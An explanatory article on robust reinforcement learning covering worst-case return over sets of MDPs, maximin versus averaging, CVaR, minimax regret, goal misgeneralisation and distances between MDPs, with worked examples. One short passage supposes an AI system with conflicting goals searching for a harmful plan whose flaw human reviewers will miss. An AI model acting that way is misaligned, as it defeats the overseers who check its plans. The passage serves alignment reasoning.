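# Robust reinforcement learning: worst-case return over similar Markov decision processes, and how their similarity is measured

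## What does it mean to judge a policy under a set of similar Markov decision processes?

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to act well when the model used to choose actions is somewhat wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program to make a series of decisions in one environment, often a simulated one. The program then usually runs in a different environment, such as a real warehouse or a clinic whose patients differ from those in the data. The robust approach defines a set of environments that the program could plausibly encounter and scores the program by its lowest result in any of them.

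### One environment

An environment is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. The reward is a number assigned to each action in each state. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. "Markov" means the process assumes that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

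A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or, more generally, after each history of states and actions so far. A policy and an MDP together determine the probability of every course of events, and therefore an average payoff. The return of the policy is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, as in every worked example here, a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, mentions another way to read the discount: 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends after any given step, with no reward from then on. On that reading 0.9 describes a process that lasts ten steps on average. The value of a state is the return from starting there, and the value function is the list of these values.

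Suppose a machine is either Up or Down, starts in Up, and has rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. In Up, the operator can choose "slow", which gives a reward of 0.7 and keeps the machine in Up, or "fast", which gives a reward of 1 but moves the machine to Down with probability p. Once Down, the machine stays there and gives no reward. Always choosing slow returns 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. If V is the expected return from always choosing fast, then V = 1 + 0.9(1 − p)V, because the first step gives 1 and the machine is still in Up with probability 1 − p. Solving for V gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). Fast is better when p = 0, where V is 10, but slow is better when p = 0.1, where V is about 5.26. The two policies tie at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%.

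### Why the MDP of use is a different one

The operator doesn't know the true p. If 29 trials of fast produce no drops, the obvious estimate is p = 0. But if p were 0.1, 29 trials without a drop would still occur with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. The data therefore make p = 0.1 unlikely but don't rule it out, and at p = 0.1 the policy that looked best under the estimate p = 0 earns little more than half the return that estimate predicted.

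Iyengar (2002) set out to solve this problem in *Robust dynamic programming*. Practitioners estimate transition probabilities from historical data and then compute the best policy as if the estimate were correct, but that policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimate. Petrik (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a model of pest control on a farm, loosely based on a fruit fly. The state is the size of the pest population, from 0 to 50, and the actions are to spray nothing or one of four pesticides of increasing strength. The best policy for the model returns $8,820. When Petrik altered the transition probabilities, keeping the sum of the absolute changes within 0.05, the same policy returned −$6,725.

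More data would fix errors of this sort, but not those that come from an inaccurate simulator or changing conditions. A simulator's friction and delays are its designers' approximations, and a policy trained on a million simulated runs adapts closely to them, even where they are wrong. Petrik observes that this problem hardly arises for chess or Atari games, where the simulator is fast and precise and a bad policy does little harm. Farming has no accurate simulator, a single trial takes a year, and a failed crop is expensive. Conditions also change as bearings wear and pests become resistant, so even a perfect estimate of last year's probabilities would be slightly wrong this year.

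### The set and the lowest return in it

The nominal MDP is the one the modeller considers the best single model. For the machine, it has p = 0. The uncertainty set (Petrik also writes "ambiguity set") contains the MDPs under which we judge the policy, here all those with p between 0 and 0.1. A policy's worst-case return is its lowest return across the MDPs in this set.

| Policy | p = 0 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | Worst-case return |
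|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 8.47 | 6.90 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Always slow | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A robust policy is one whose worst-case return is the highest attainable. Writing U for the uncertainty set and R(π, M) for the return of policy π in the MDP M, the robust objective is

max over π of ( min over M in U of R(π, M) ).

The nominal choice is therefore fast and the robust choice is slow. The best return any policy can get in the MDP with p = 0.1 is 7, so no policy, even one that mixes the two actions or switches between them, has a worst-case return above 7.

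In this example, choosing the robust policy lowers the return by 3 if p really is 0. Petrik's farm shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. With errors of up to 0.05 for each state and action separately, the nominal policy has a worst-case return of −$7,961. The robust policy's worst-case return is −$27, but it earns only $7,125 if the nominal model is right. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on why one cares about the worst case.

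If the real MDP belongs to the set, a policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its real return, not a forecast of it. Grand-Clément gives a probabilistic version of this guarantee for sets estimated from data. If a statistical procedure produces sets that contain the true transition probabilities at least 95% of the time, then the robust policy's true return is no lower than its computed worst case at least 95% of the time. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so the 95% no longer applies if the machine wears out after the data are collected.

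### An adversary who moves second

The minimum in the formula is usually pictured as the choice of an adversary, which much of the literature calls "nature". The decision maker commits to a policy, and the adversary sees it and then picks the member of the set that gives that policy the lowest return. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum, so the real environment need not be hostile. But the picture does show that the order of moves is part of the definition.

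Moving second never leaves a player worse off, because that player can respond to the first player's choice. In the machine example, the order makes no difference. If nature fixes p first and the operator then picks the better action, nature minimizes the return by choosing any p of 1/21 or more, and the return is again 7.

One of Grand-Clément's examples, retold here with buttons, gives a different result. A player presses one of two buttons. One leads to a good state with reward 1, the other to a bad state with reward 0, and from either state the player returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two MDPs, which differ only in which button leads to the good state. A player who knows which MDP it is collects 1 at every second step, for a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), about 4.74.

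A player who has to commit before nature picks does worse. Always pressing left guarantees nothing. Tossing a fair coin at every visit guarantees half of 4.74, about 2.37, and no policy that looks only at the current state can guarantee more. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see where the button leads, and press the good button from then on, which returns about 4.29 on average in either MDP. That is still 0.45 less than the player could get by choosing after nature. Memory can help over a set of MDPs because the history carries information about which one the player is in. It doesn't help in a single known MDP, where there is always a policy with one fixed action per state that attains the best return.

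All of this assumes that nature picks one MDP and keeps it. If nature may swap the buttons between visits, what the player has learned is useless and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. If nature may also see which button the player has pressed before deciding where it leads, the guarantee is 0. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the expected reward is 75 if nature cannot see the latest action and 55 if it can. So a worst-case return is hard to interpret without knowing how often nature may choose and what it can see when it does.

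These distinctions stop mattering for an important class of sets, called rectangular, in which the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the rest. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that, for discounted problems with a rectangular set and no final step, the best guarantee is the same whether nature chooses once or anew at every step, and whichever side moves first. The set for the machine is rectangular because only one probability is uncertain, but the set for the buttons is not, because a single unknown fact determines where both of them lead.

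### What may differ, and how to draw the set

So far only the transition probabilities have varied, and most of the theory is about them, but rewards can vary too. If each reward can take any value in its own interval, the worst case is easy to find because every reward is at its lower end, whatever the policy. For example, if the reward for fast can be anything from 0.8 to 1 and p stays at 0, the worst-case return of fast is 8. If there is instead a single limit on the combined error in the rewards, the worst case depends on how often the policy visits each state. The worst case is even harder to find for transition probabilities, because the effect of changing them depends on the values of the states they lead to, and those values also depend on the transition probabilities.

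The states may also differ. A simulator might have only the states Up and Down, while the real machine also has the state Overheated. The probability of moving to Overheated then has no counterpart in the simulator, so the two MDPs cannot be compared entry by entry. Comparing them requires a different tool, the bisimulation metric, which compares states by their immediate and future rewards.

According to Grand-Clément, applications typically define the set by a distance and a radius. The set then contains every MDP within that radius of the nominal MDP. The radius can differ from one state and action to another, so that it is smaller where there are more observations. A set can also be a list. Suilen and colleagues describe "multi-environment MDPs", which share their states, actions and rewards and have a finite list of possible transition probabilities. Roboticists use them when a robot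 may have to act in any of several environments. The set can also be a family with a parameter, such as p from 0 to 0.1. In larger models, one parameter, such as the friction of a floor, may affect many transition probabilities at once.

A ball around the nominal MDP contains every MDP within a chosen distance, including those with combinations of errors that no single physical cause would produce. It excludes every MDP farther away, however likely. A list can contain two very different MDPs and nothing in between, as in the button example.

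### Two distances between probability distributions

Measuring a radius around transition probabilities requires a distance between probability distributions. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines the total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1 and, with a finite number of outcomes, equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities. After fast, the probabilities of Up and Down are 1 and 0 if p = 0, and 0.9 and 0.1 if p = 0.1, so the total variation distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1. Petrik's limit of 0.05 on the pest model is on the sum before halving, so it equals a total variation distance of 0.025.

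In these terms, the machine's uncertainty set has a radius of 0.1 for fast in Up and 0 everywhere else. Giving every state and action a radius of 0.1 would change the robust choice from slow back to fast. Slow could then also drop the machine to Down, with probability up to 0.1, which would lower its worst-case return to 0.7/0.19, or about 3.68, while fast would still have 5.26. The nominal MDP and the largest error are the same in both cases, so the change in the robust choice comes entirely from the assumption about where errors can occur.

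Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the least work needed to move the probability mass of one distribution onto the other, where the work of moving a piece of mass is its size times the distance it travels. Gibbs and Su cite an example that shows the difference. Under one distribution, a cart is certain to be at position 0. Under the other, it is at 0 with probability 0.9 and at 10 with probability 0.1. The least work comes from moving a mass of 0.1 over a distance of 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 1, while the total variation distance is 0.1. If the far position is instead 1,000 and has probability 0.001, the Wasserstein distance is still 1, but the total variation distance falls to 0.001.

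Total variation distance can also be large when Wasserstein distance is small. If one distribution puts a cart at 0 with certainty and another puts it at 0.01 with certainty, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but their Wasserstein distance is 0.01. For positions and speeds, Wasserstein distance often better matches what an engineer would call a small error. However, someone has to choose a distance between states, and for Up and Down there is no obvious choice. If the distance between any two different states is set to 1, Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance.

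### Where the idea comes from

Petrik traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on managing inventories with imprecise models. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, by J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave (1973), already contains the max-min objective in game-theoretic form, alongside a Bayesian alternative. In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001), Bagnell, Ng and Schneider connected the subject to robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand the worst disturbance of a limited size. Iyengar took the worst-case definition of a policy's reward from robust optimisation, in which a solution is judged by its worst result over the possible values of uncertain inputs. He took the structure of his sets from economists' work on decisions with several candidate probability distributions.

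The theory in its present form dates from two 2005 journal papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. They worked largely independently, and Iyengar learned of the other work, which was developed for an aircraft routing problem, while preparing his own for publication. Earlier writers had restricted the transition probabilities to a region without explaining how to obtain that region from data, and by Iyengar's account their robust problems took at least ten times as much computation as the ordinary ones. Both 2005 papers built their sets of transition probabilities from statistical confidence regions and showed that, for suitable sets, finding a robust policy takes only slightly more computation than finding an ordinary one.

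## Why judge a policy by its worst case rather than its average?

On the machine, the robust policy gives up 3 out of a possible 10 if the nominal model is right, so judging policies by their worst case needs a justification. The rule, usually called maximin, is older than robust MDPs. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it around the middle of the twentieth century for decisions in which nobody knows the state of the world. It scores each option by its worst outcome and picks the option with the highest score. The robust objective is maximin with policies as the options and the MDPs of the uncertainty set as the possible states of the world.

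### What the average needs

The obvious rival is the average. Suppose the modeller has a prior, meaning a probability μ(M) for each MDP M in the uncertainty set. The average-case objective is then

max over π of ( sum over M in U of μ(M) R(π, M) ).

If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, fast averages (10 + 5.26)/2 = 7.63 and slow averages 7, so fast has the higher average. This remains true until the probability that p = 0.1 passes 63%. The worst case doesn't depend on these probabilities, so slow would still have the better worst case even if p = 0.1 had only a 1% chance and fast averaged 9.95.

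Averaging the returns is different from computing the return in the average MDP. At even odds, p averages 0.05, and at p = 0.05 the fast policy returns only 6.90. The average of the returns is higher because the return falls steeply near p = 0 and more slowly after that. The average return also depends on the shape of the prior. If every p between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely, the fast policy averages 7.13, barely more than the slow policy.

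### Probabilities that nobody can defend

One argument for using the worst case is that the modeller often has no reliable prior over the possible MDPs. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes the robust approach as "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty with known odds from uncertainty without them. A robust method needs a set of plausible MDPs but not their probabilities.

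Judging a choice by its worst case can arguably be rational. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. No single prior explains this preference, because any prior gives at least one colour a chance of 50% or more. But the preference makes sense if people consider every proportion possible and judge each bet by its worst case, since the chance of winning is then 0% for either colour and 50% for the coin.

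In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some convex set of priors. Besides standard conditions such as transitivity, they assumed that hedging between two equally good options never makes things worse, and that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The theorem doesn't fix the set of priors, which could be very narrow. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to maximising ordinary expected utility.

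So the modeller now makes the judgement about plausibility when choosing the set. After 29 trials of fast without a drop, a 95% confidence bound puts p below about 0.1, and slow has the better worst case. A Bayesian who starts with every p from 0 to 1 equally likely and updates on the same trials gets an average of about 8 for fast and picks fast. But slow is the robust choice only if the set includes values of p above 1/21, which requires a confidence level above about 76%. At 70%, the bound is about 0.041 and the robust choice is fast. A modeller who can't defend a prior still has to defend the confidence level, or whatever else sets the radius, though that may be easier.

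### A bound that holds for every member

A policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its average return under every prior over the set of Markov decision processes, because a weighted average is never lower than its smallest term. An engineer who shows that the worst case is acceptable therefore doesn't have to settle which prior is right. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though most people's messages have no eavesdropper, because a cipher that is safe under that assumption is also safe under milder ones.

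This is a good reason to compute the worst case, but a weaker reason to choose a policy by it. If a worst-case return of 5 is good enough for the machine, both policies are acceptable, and the operator can choose the fast policy for its higher average. If the minimum is 6, only the slow policy is acceptable. In some problems no policy has an acceptable worst case, and maximin then picks the least bad guarantee, however much return that policy gives up in the other MDPs.

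John Harsanyi made the classic objection to choosing by the worst case in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of John Rawls's theory of justice. In his example, someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Since death is the worst outcome, someone who chooses by the worst case must take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash.

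Harsanyi's example applies only partly to the robust objective. The objective still takes an expectation within each MDP, so a crash with a known probability of one in ten million gets a weight of one in ten million. The adversary chooses only the MDP. If the crash probability is below one in a million in every MDP in the set, flying loses almost nothing in the worst case. The absurdity returns if the set is wide enough to include an MDP in which planes usually crash. Rigter makes the same complaint about robust optimisation in general, that it may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one. In practice, some of the over-caution arises because many sets are rectangular, which lets every error take its worst value at once.

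### Losses that nobody can undo

A common reason for caution is that some losses can't be undone. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a few. He also doubts that passengers would be reassured to hear that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes.

The two examples mix luck, the randomness that remains when the MDP is known, with ignorance about which MDP it is. A company that runs 1,000 machines on fast can expect luck to average out, but not an error in p, because every machine shares it. The company earns either about 10 or about 5.26 per machine, with equal probability. This supports more caution about ignorance than about luck, and the robust objective accordingly averages over luck and takes the worst case over MDPs.

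The robust objective gives no protection against bad luck, because the return it uses for each model is still an average over outcomes. If p is known to be 0.1, one fast machine in ten drops after its first step and earns 1 in total, but the worst-case return is still 5.26, the average over all the machines. For a treatment with a known rate of serious harm, a robust objective is unsuitable unless the reward already reflects how much the harm matters.

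Maximizing the average return can also lead to a cautious policy if the rewards include a penalty for harm. If Down gives a reward of −0.27 per step instead of 0, slow also has the higher average return at even odds. So the permanence of a loss is not by itself an argument against averaging. The argument for using the worst case is stronger when nobody can say how large the penalty should be, or when the first failure would leave no chance to correct the model.

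### Search that finds the model's errors

A planner searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, but a prediction can be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose ten policies all return 7, and the model's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The highest estimate is then too high unless all ten are too low, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Rigter describes this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from a fixed dataset. A policy optimised in a model learned from the data tends to exploit regions that the data don't cover, where the model is inaccurate.

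A worst-case objective removes the incentive to favor regions with little data, provided that the set of MDPs is wide there. This is a strong argument against trusting a single estimated MDP, but a weaker one against averaging over a prior, because a well-chosen prior also discounts estimates that rest on little data.

The argument is stronger when an adversary is searching too. Research on AI alignment, which asks how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, often assumes the worst for this reason. Suppose people check the plans of a system whose goals conflict with theirs. If the system searches for a harmful plan whose flaw the reviewers will miss, it may find one even if such plans are very rare. The share of such plans among all possible plans therefore doesn't indicate the risk, as it would if the plan were drawn at random. Training is different because the training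 process doesn't search for a harmful policy. If half of the policies it could produce are harmless, the odds of getting a harmless one may be about even.

Worst-case thinking is also useful when there is no opponent, because it makes us count dangers that are easy to dismiss one at a time. If a project faces 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%. An average over a good prior would also count all these dangers.

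### Between the average and the worst case

Several criteria lie between the two. A percentile criterion asks for the highest return that a policy reaches with a stated probability. For a tolerance ε, it seeks the policy π and the largest number y such that

Pr( R(π, M) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over MDPs M drawn from the prior. With even odds and ε = 0.1, fast scores 5.26 and slow scores 7. With ε = 0.5, fast scores 10. Grand-Clément notes that robust MDPs are related to guarantees of this type. The link is easy to see: if the uncertainty set has a prior probability of at least 1 − ε, then the worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on the percentile score. The weakness of a percentile is that it ignores how bad things are beyond the cut-off. At ε = 0.1, a slight loss and a ruinous one in the worst tenth of cases look the same.

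Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by taking the mean of the worst cases. At level λ it is the mean return over the worst share λ of the probability. Grand-Clément also gives an equivalent form, which for a prior over MDPs reads

CVaR at level λ = min over μ′ of ( sum over M of μ′(M) R(π, M) ), where μ′(M) ≤ μ(M)/λ for every M.

Here μ′ is another probability distribution over the same MDPs. An adversary may shift probability towards the bad ones, but may not multiply any MDP's probability by more than 1/λ. With even odds and λ = 0.9, the weight on p = 0.1 can rise from 0.5 to 0.556, and fast scores 7.37. Fast keeps the higher score until λ falls to about 0.79. Lowering λ moves CVaR from the average return at λ = 1 to the worst-case return at λ = 0.5, where the adversary can put all the weight on p = 0.1.

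### Risk aversion rewritten as a worst case

That a measure of risk can take the form of a minimum over distributions is no peculiarity of CVaR. A risk measure turns a random payoff into a single score. Theorists call it coherent if it meets four conditions:

- a payoff that is never lower than another gets a score at least as high;
- adding a sure amount to the payoff adds the same amount to the score;
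- multiplying the payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by that number;
- a weighted mixture of two payoffs scores at least the weighted average of their scores.

When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected payoff over some closed convex set of probability distributions. A person who judges risk this way therefore makes the same choices as someone facing an adversary who picks the distribution from that set.

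In some cases the set is a ball around the original distribution. For example, the entropic value at risk limits the adversary to distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is at most −log λ. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For the machine at even odds and λ = 0.9, the limit allows a weight of about 0.73 on p = 0.1. Fast then scores 6.56, which is lower than slow's score, although fast scores higher than slow under CVaR with the same λ. Other measures fail only the condition on multiplication. With these, the adversary may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty that grows as the distribution departs further from the original. Some writers call this approach "soft-robust".

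The equivalence makes using the worst case seem less unusual, since ordinary risk aversion already involves one. It also shows that the choice of uncertainty set can reflect a preference for caution as well as evidence about the world, and these require sets of different sizes.

When the MDP is known and the random payoff is the total reward of one run, however, the adversary's set contains distributions over whole sequences of states. Grand-Clément shows how to convert these into transition probabilities, but the converted probabilities generally depend on the entire history. For example, with p = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the worst tenth of fast runs are those that drop after the first step, and the score is 1, as if p were 1 at that step. No MDP with p between 0 and 0.1 gives that score. Risk aversion about luck therefore doesn't reduce to a robust MDP with an ordinary set.

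### Regret

Regret compares a policy with what was possible. In the MDP M, the regret of π is

G(π, M) = max over π′ of R(π′, M) − R(π, M),

and the minimax regret criterion, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. On the machine, fast has no regret at p = 0 and a regret of 7 − 5.26 = 1.74 at p = 0.1. Slow has a regret of 3 at p = 0 and none at p = 0.1. Of the two, minimax regret picks fast.

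| Rule (p = 0 or 0.1; even odds where needed) | Always fast | Always slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7.63 | 7 | fast |
| Return reached with 90% probability | 5.26 | 7 | slow |
| CVaR, worst 90% of cases | 7.37 | 7 | fast |
| CVaR, worst 50% of cases | 5.26 | 7 | slow |
| Worst-case return | 5.26 | 7 | slow |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1.74 | 3 | fast |

Randomising lowers the maximum expected regret further. An operator who picks fast with probability 0.63 at the first step, and then repeats that choice forever, has an expected regret of 1.10 at both values of p, which is the lowest maximum any policy can achieve.

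Like the worst case, minimax regret needs no prior. It is less prone to pointless caution, because an MDP in which every policy does badly produces no regret and so doesn't affect the choice. But adding a policy that nobody guided by regret would use can reverse the ranking of two others. For example, a third policy that returns 9 if p = 0.1 and nothing if p = 0 would be rejected because its regret at p = 0 is 10. Yet including it raises the regret at p = 0.1 to 3.74 for fast and 2 for slow, so slow, with a maximum regret of 3, now beats fast.

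Regret is also hard to compute, because it requires knowing the best attainable return in every MDP in the set. Rigter proposes an approximation and reports that an earlier version of the work wrongly claimed the method was exact under certain assumptions.

### Regret and the wrong goal

Regret is also useful in training. A policy sometimes learns a goal that matches the intended one in nearly all training environments but differs from it elsewhere. In new environments, the policy may then remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, a policy that goes to the corner gets almost as much reward as one that goes to the cheese.

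They prove two results about policies that training has optimised only to within a tolerance ε. Each maze is an MDP, and returns lie between 0 and 1. If mazes that separate the two goals make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can be within ε of the best average return. For example, if ε is 0.01 and 1% of training mazes separate the goals, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Minimax regret rules this out because the policy sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and hence under any mixture of mazes it meets later.

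The experiments used three simulated grid worlds. One had cheese usually in the corner, another had cheese usually on a dish, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels in the third world had many chests and few keys, which rewards collecting every key, while the test levels had many keys and few chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separate the goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with none and all as baselines, and tested each policy on 256 levels that separate them. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, which optimizes for the average, with two methods that estimate regret and train more on high-regret levels. PLR⊥ replays levels it has already drawn, and ACCEL also edits them to make new ones.

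In the corner and keys worlds, average-based training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish world, 1% was enough. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL did best when an exact algorithm computed each level's highest attainable return, generalising correctly in every world at every share above zero. When it had to estimate that return from past attempts, it did worse than average-based training in the keys world, where an agent seldom gets a high return in the rare levels by chance. If no training level distinguished the goals, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create such levels.

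So current training methods only partly achieve the ideal the theorem describes. The theorem also assumes that the designers can train in the separating levels and that the reward there is correct, which may be the hardest condition to meet outside a grid world.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that worst-case return does not give the same protection, because it too can permit goal misgeneralisation when some levels have a low best return. For example, if the walls of one maze cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy returns 0 there. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, including one that never looks for cheese.

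### Choosing among policies that tie

A policy's worst-case return doesn't measure how well it does in the other MDPs in the set, and the walled-off cheese is an extreme example of this. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem by adding a second test for policies with the same worst-case return. They also argue that the usual adversary is often unrealistic, since the wind doesn't respond to a drone's control policy.

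One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every MDP of the set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. In one example, the agent starts in a state that gives no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1. One action succeeds with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and counts as robust. The second action is better at every other ξ, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the second action returns 6.21 and the first returns 4.5.

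Abate and colleagues prove that a policy that is both robust and best-effort always exists if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Their algorithm finds one with little more computation than finding any robust policy. The mazes lack this independence because one layout fixes the transitions in every state. The definition still applies to them, though, since a mouse that finds the cheese whenever it can strictly dominates one that always goes to the corner.

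Choosing a best-effort policy addresses the objection only when several policies tie for the best worst-case return. In the machine example, slow is the only robust policy, and no policy dominates it because it is the best policy at p = 0.1. A policy that gave up 0.01 in the worst case to gain 3 everywhere else would still rank below the robust policy.

Dominance and the worst case also appear together in decision theory. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats preferring one choice to another as objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in a set, and as subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility over the set is at least as high. The objective standard is hard to dispute, but it often leaves two choices unranked, as it does with fast and slow. Comparing worst cases always ranks them, but is more pessimistic than the evidence alone requires.

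### When the true environment is in no hypothesis

Every guarantee so far assumes that the real MDP is in the set. Bayesian learning similarly assumes that the prior gives the truth nonzero probability. Both assumptions are doubtful for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would be far too large for the agent to compute with, especially if the world contains the agent itself or others as capable as it is.

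*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run contains only the other side. More data never fixes the predictions, because no hypothesis in the learner's prior describes the sequence.

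The same essay gives an example in which a set of distributions helps. An agent called Omega poses one of two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Betting would be favourable if Omega chose the question at random, but Omega can predict both the answers and the bets, and asks a question that the bettor will get wrong whenever there is one. The bettor is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so a bet loses an average of $0.475 (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475). A Bayesian who assumes that the bet does not affect the answer keeps betting and losing. An agent that considers every rule Omega might use to select questions finds that every bet has a negative worst-case value, and declines. A Bayesian could also decline, but would need a hypothesis that links the bet to the answer.

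Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor set out the general theory, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis in this theory can be a partial description of the environment that leaves a set of possibilities open, and the agent applies the worst case only within that set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, illustrate the idea with a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and the objects around it fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can have at most a set of probabilities for the people in the house, who may react to what it did earlier.

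In their formal version, a model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over observations. In every round nature picks any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened. The value of a model is the highest worst-case expected reward of any action:

value of M = max over a of ( min over ν in M(a) of the expected reward under ν ).

The learner doesn't know which model is true. Its regret over T rounds is T times the value of the true model minus its expected total reward. This differs from regret in a single MDP because the benchmark is a worst case. Appel and Kosoy choose this benchmark because, in some robust MDPs, competing with the best action in hindsight leads to regret that grows exponentially with episode length.

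Judging policies by their worst case need not make a learner over-cautious. Several models can be true at once, some vaguer than others, and a learner with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. Suppose an operator gets a new machine in every episode and considers two models, one with p up to 0.1 and one with p up to 0.02. If p never exceeds 0.02, both are true. The first guarantees a return of only 7, but the second guarantees 8.47, so over many machines a low-regret learner's average return approaches at least 8.47. The learner is pessimistic only about what the most favourable true model leaves uncertain. The class must still contain a true model, even if it is vague, and the guarantee is useful only if at least one true model is informative enough.

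For learning robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 for the earlier bound. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

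Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study running time in a simpler setting, the bandit, where the learner repeatedly chooses among options. Kosoy introduced the robust version in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). When the rewards and constraints in each hypothesis are linear, and the options and outcomes form balls, the 2026 paper gives a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows as √T, again up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on that rate. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

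## How far apart are two MDPs with the same states, and how much can returns differ?

Drawing an uncertainty set as a ball around the nominal MDP requires a distance between whole MDPs, not just between two distributions. When two MDPs share their states, actions and rewards, only the transition probabilities can differ, and the usual distance is the largest gap over all states and actions:

d(M, M′) = max over s and a of D( P(· | s, a), P′(· | s, a) )

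Here P(· | s, a) is the distribution over next states after action a in state s, and D is a distance between distributions. Many papers use the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The L1 distance between the machine with p = 0 and the machine with p = 0.1 is 0.2.

### What each distance lets in

Besides total variation and Wasserstein distance, Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use two divergences. For a nominal distribution P° and an alternative P over next states x, they are

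chi-squared: sum over x of (P(x) − P°(x))² / P°(x)

Kullback–Leibler: sum over x of P(x) log( P(x) / P°(x) )

Both formulas divide by the nominal probability. If a transition has zero probability in the nominal MDP but positive probability in the alternative, the divergence is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains the alternative. In the machine example with a nominal p of 0, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the nominal distribution for fast contains only p = 0, whatever its finite radius, and fast is the robust choice.

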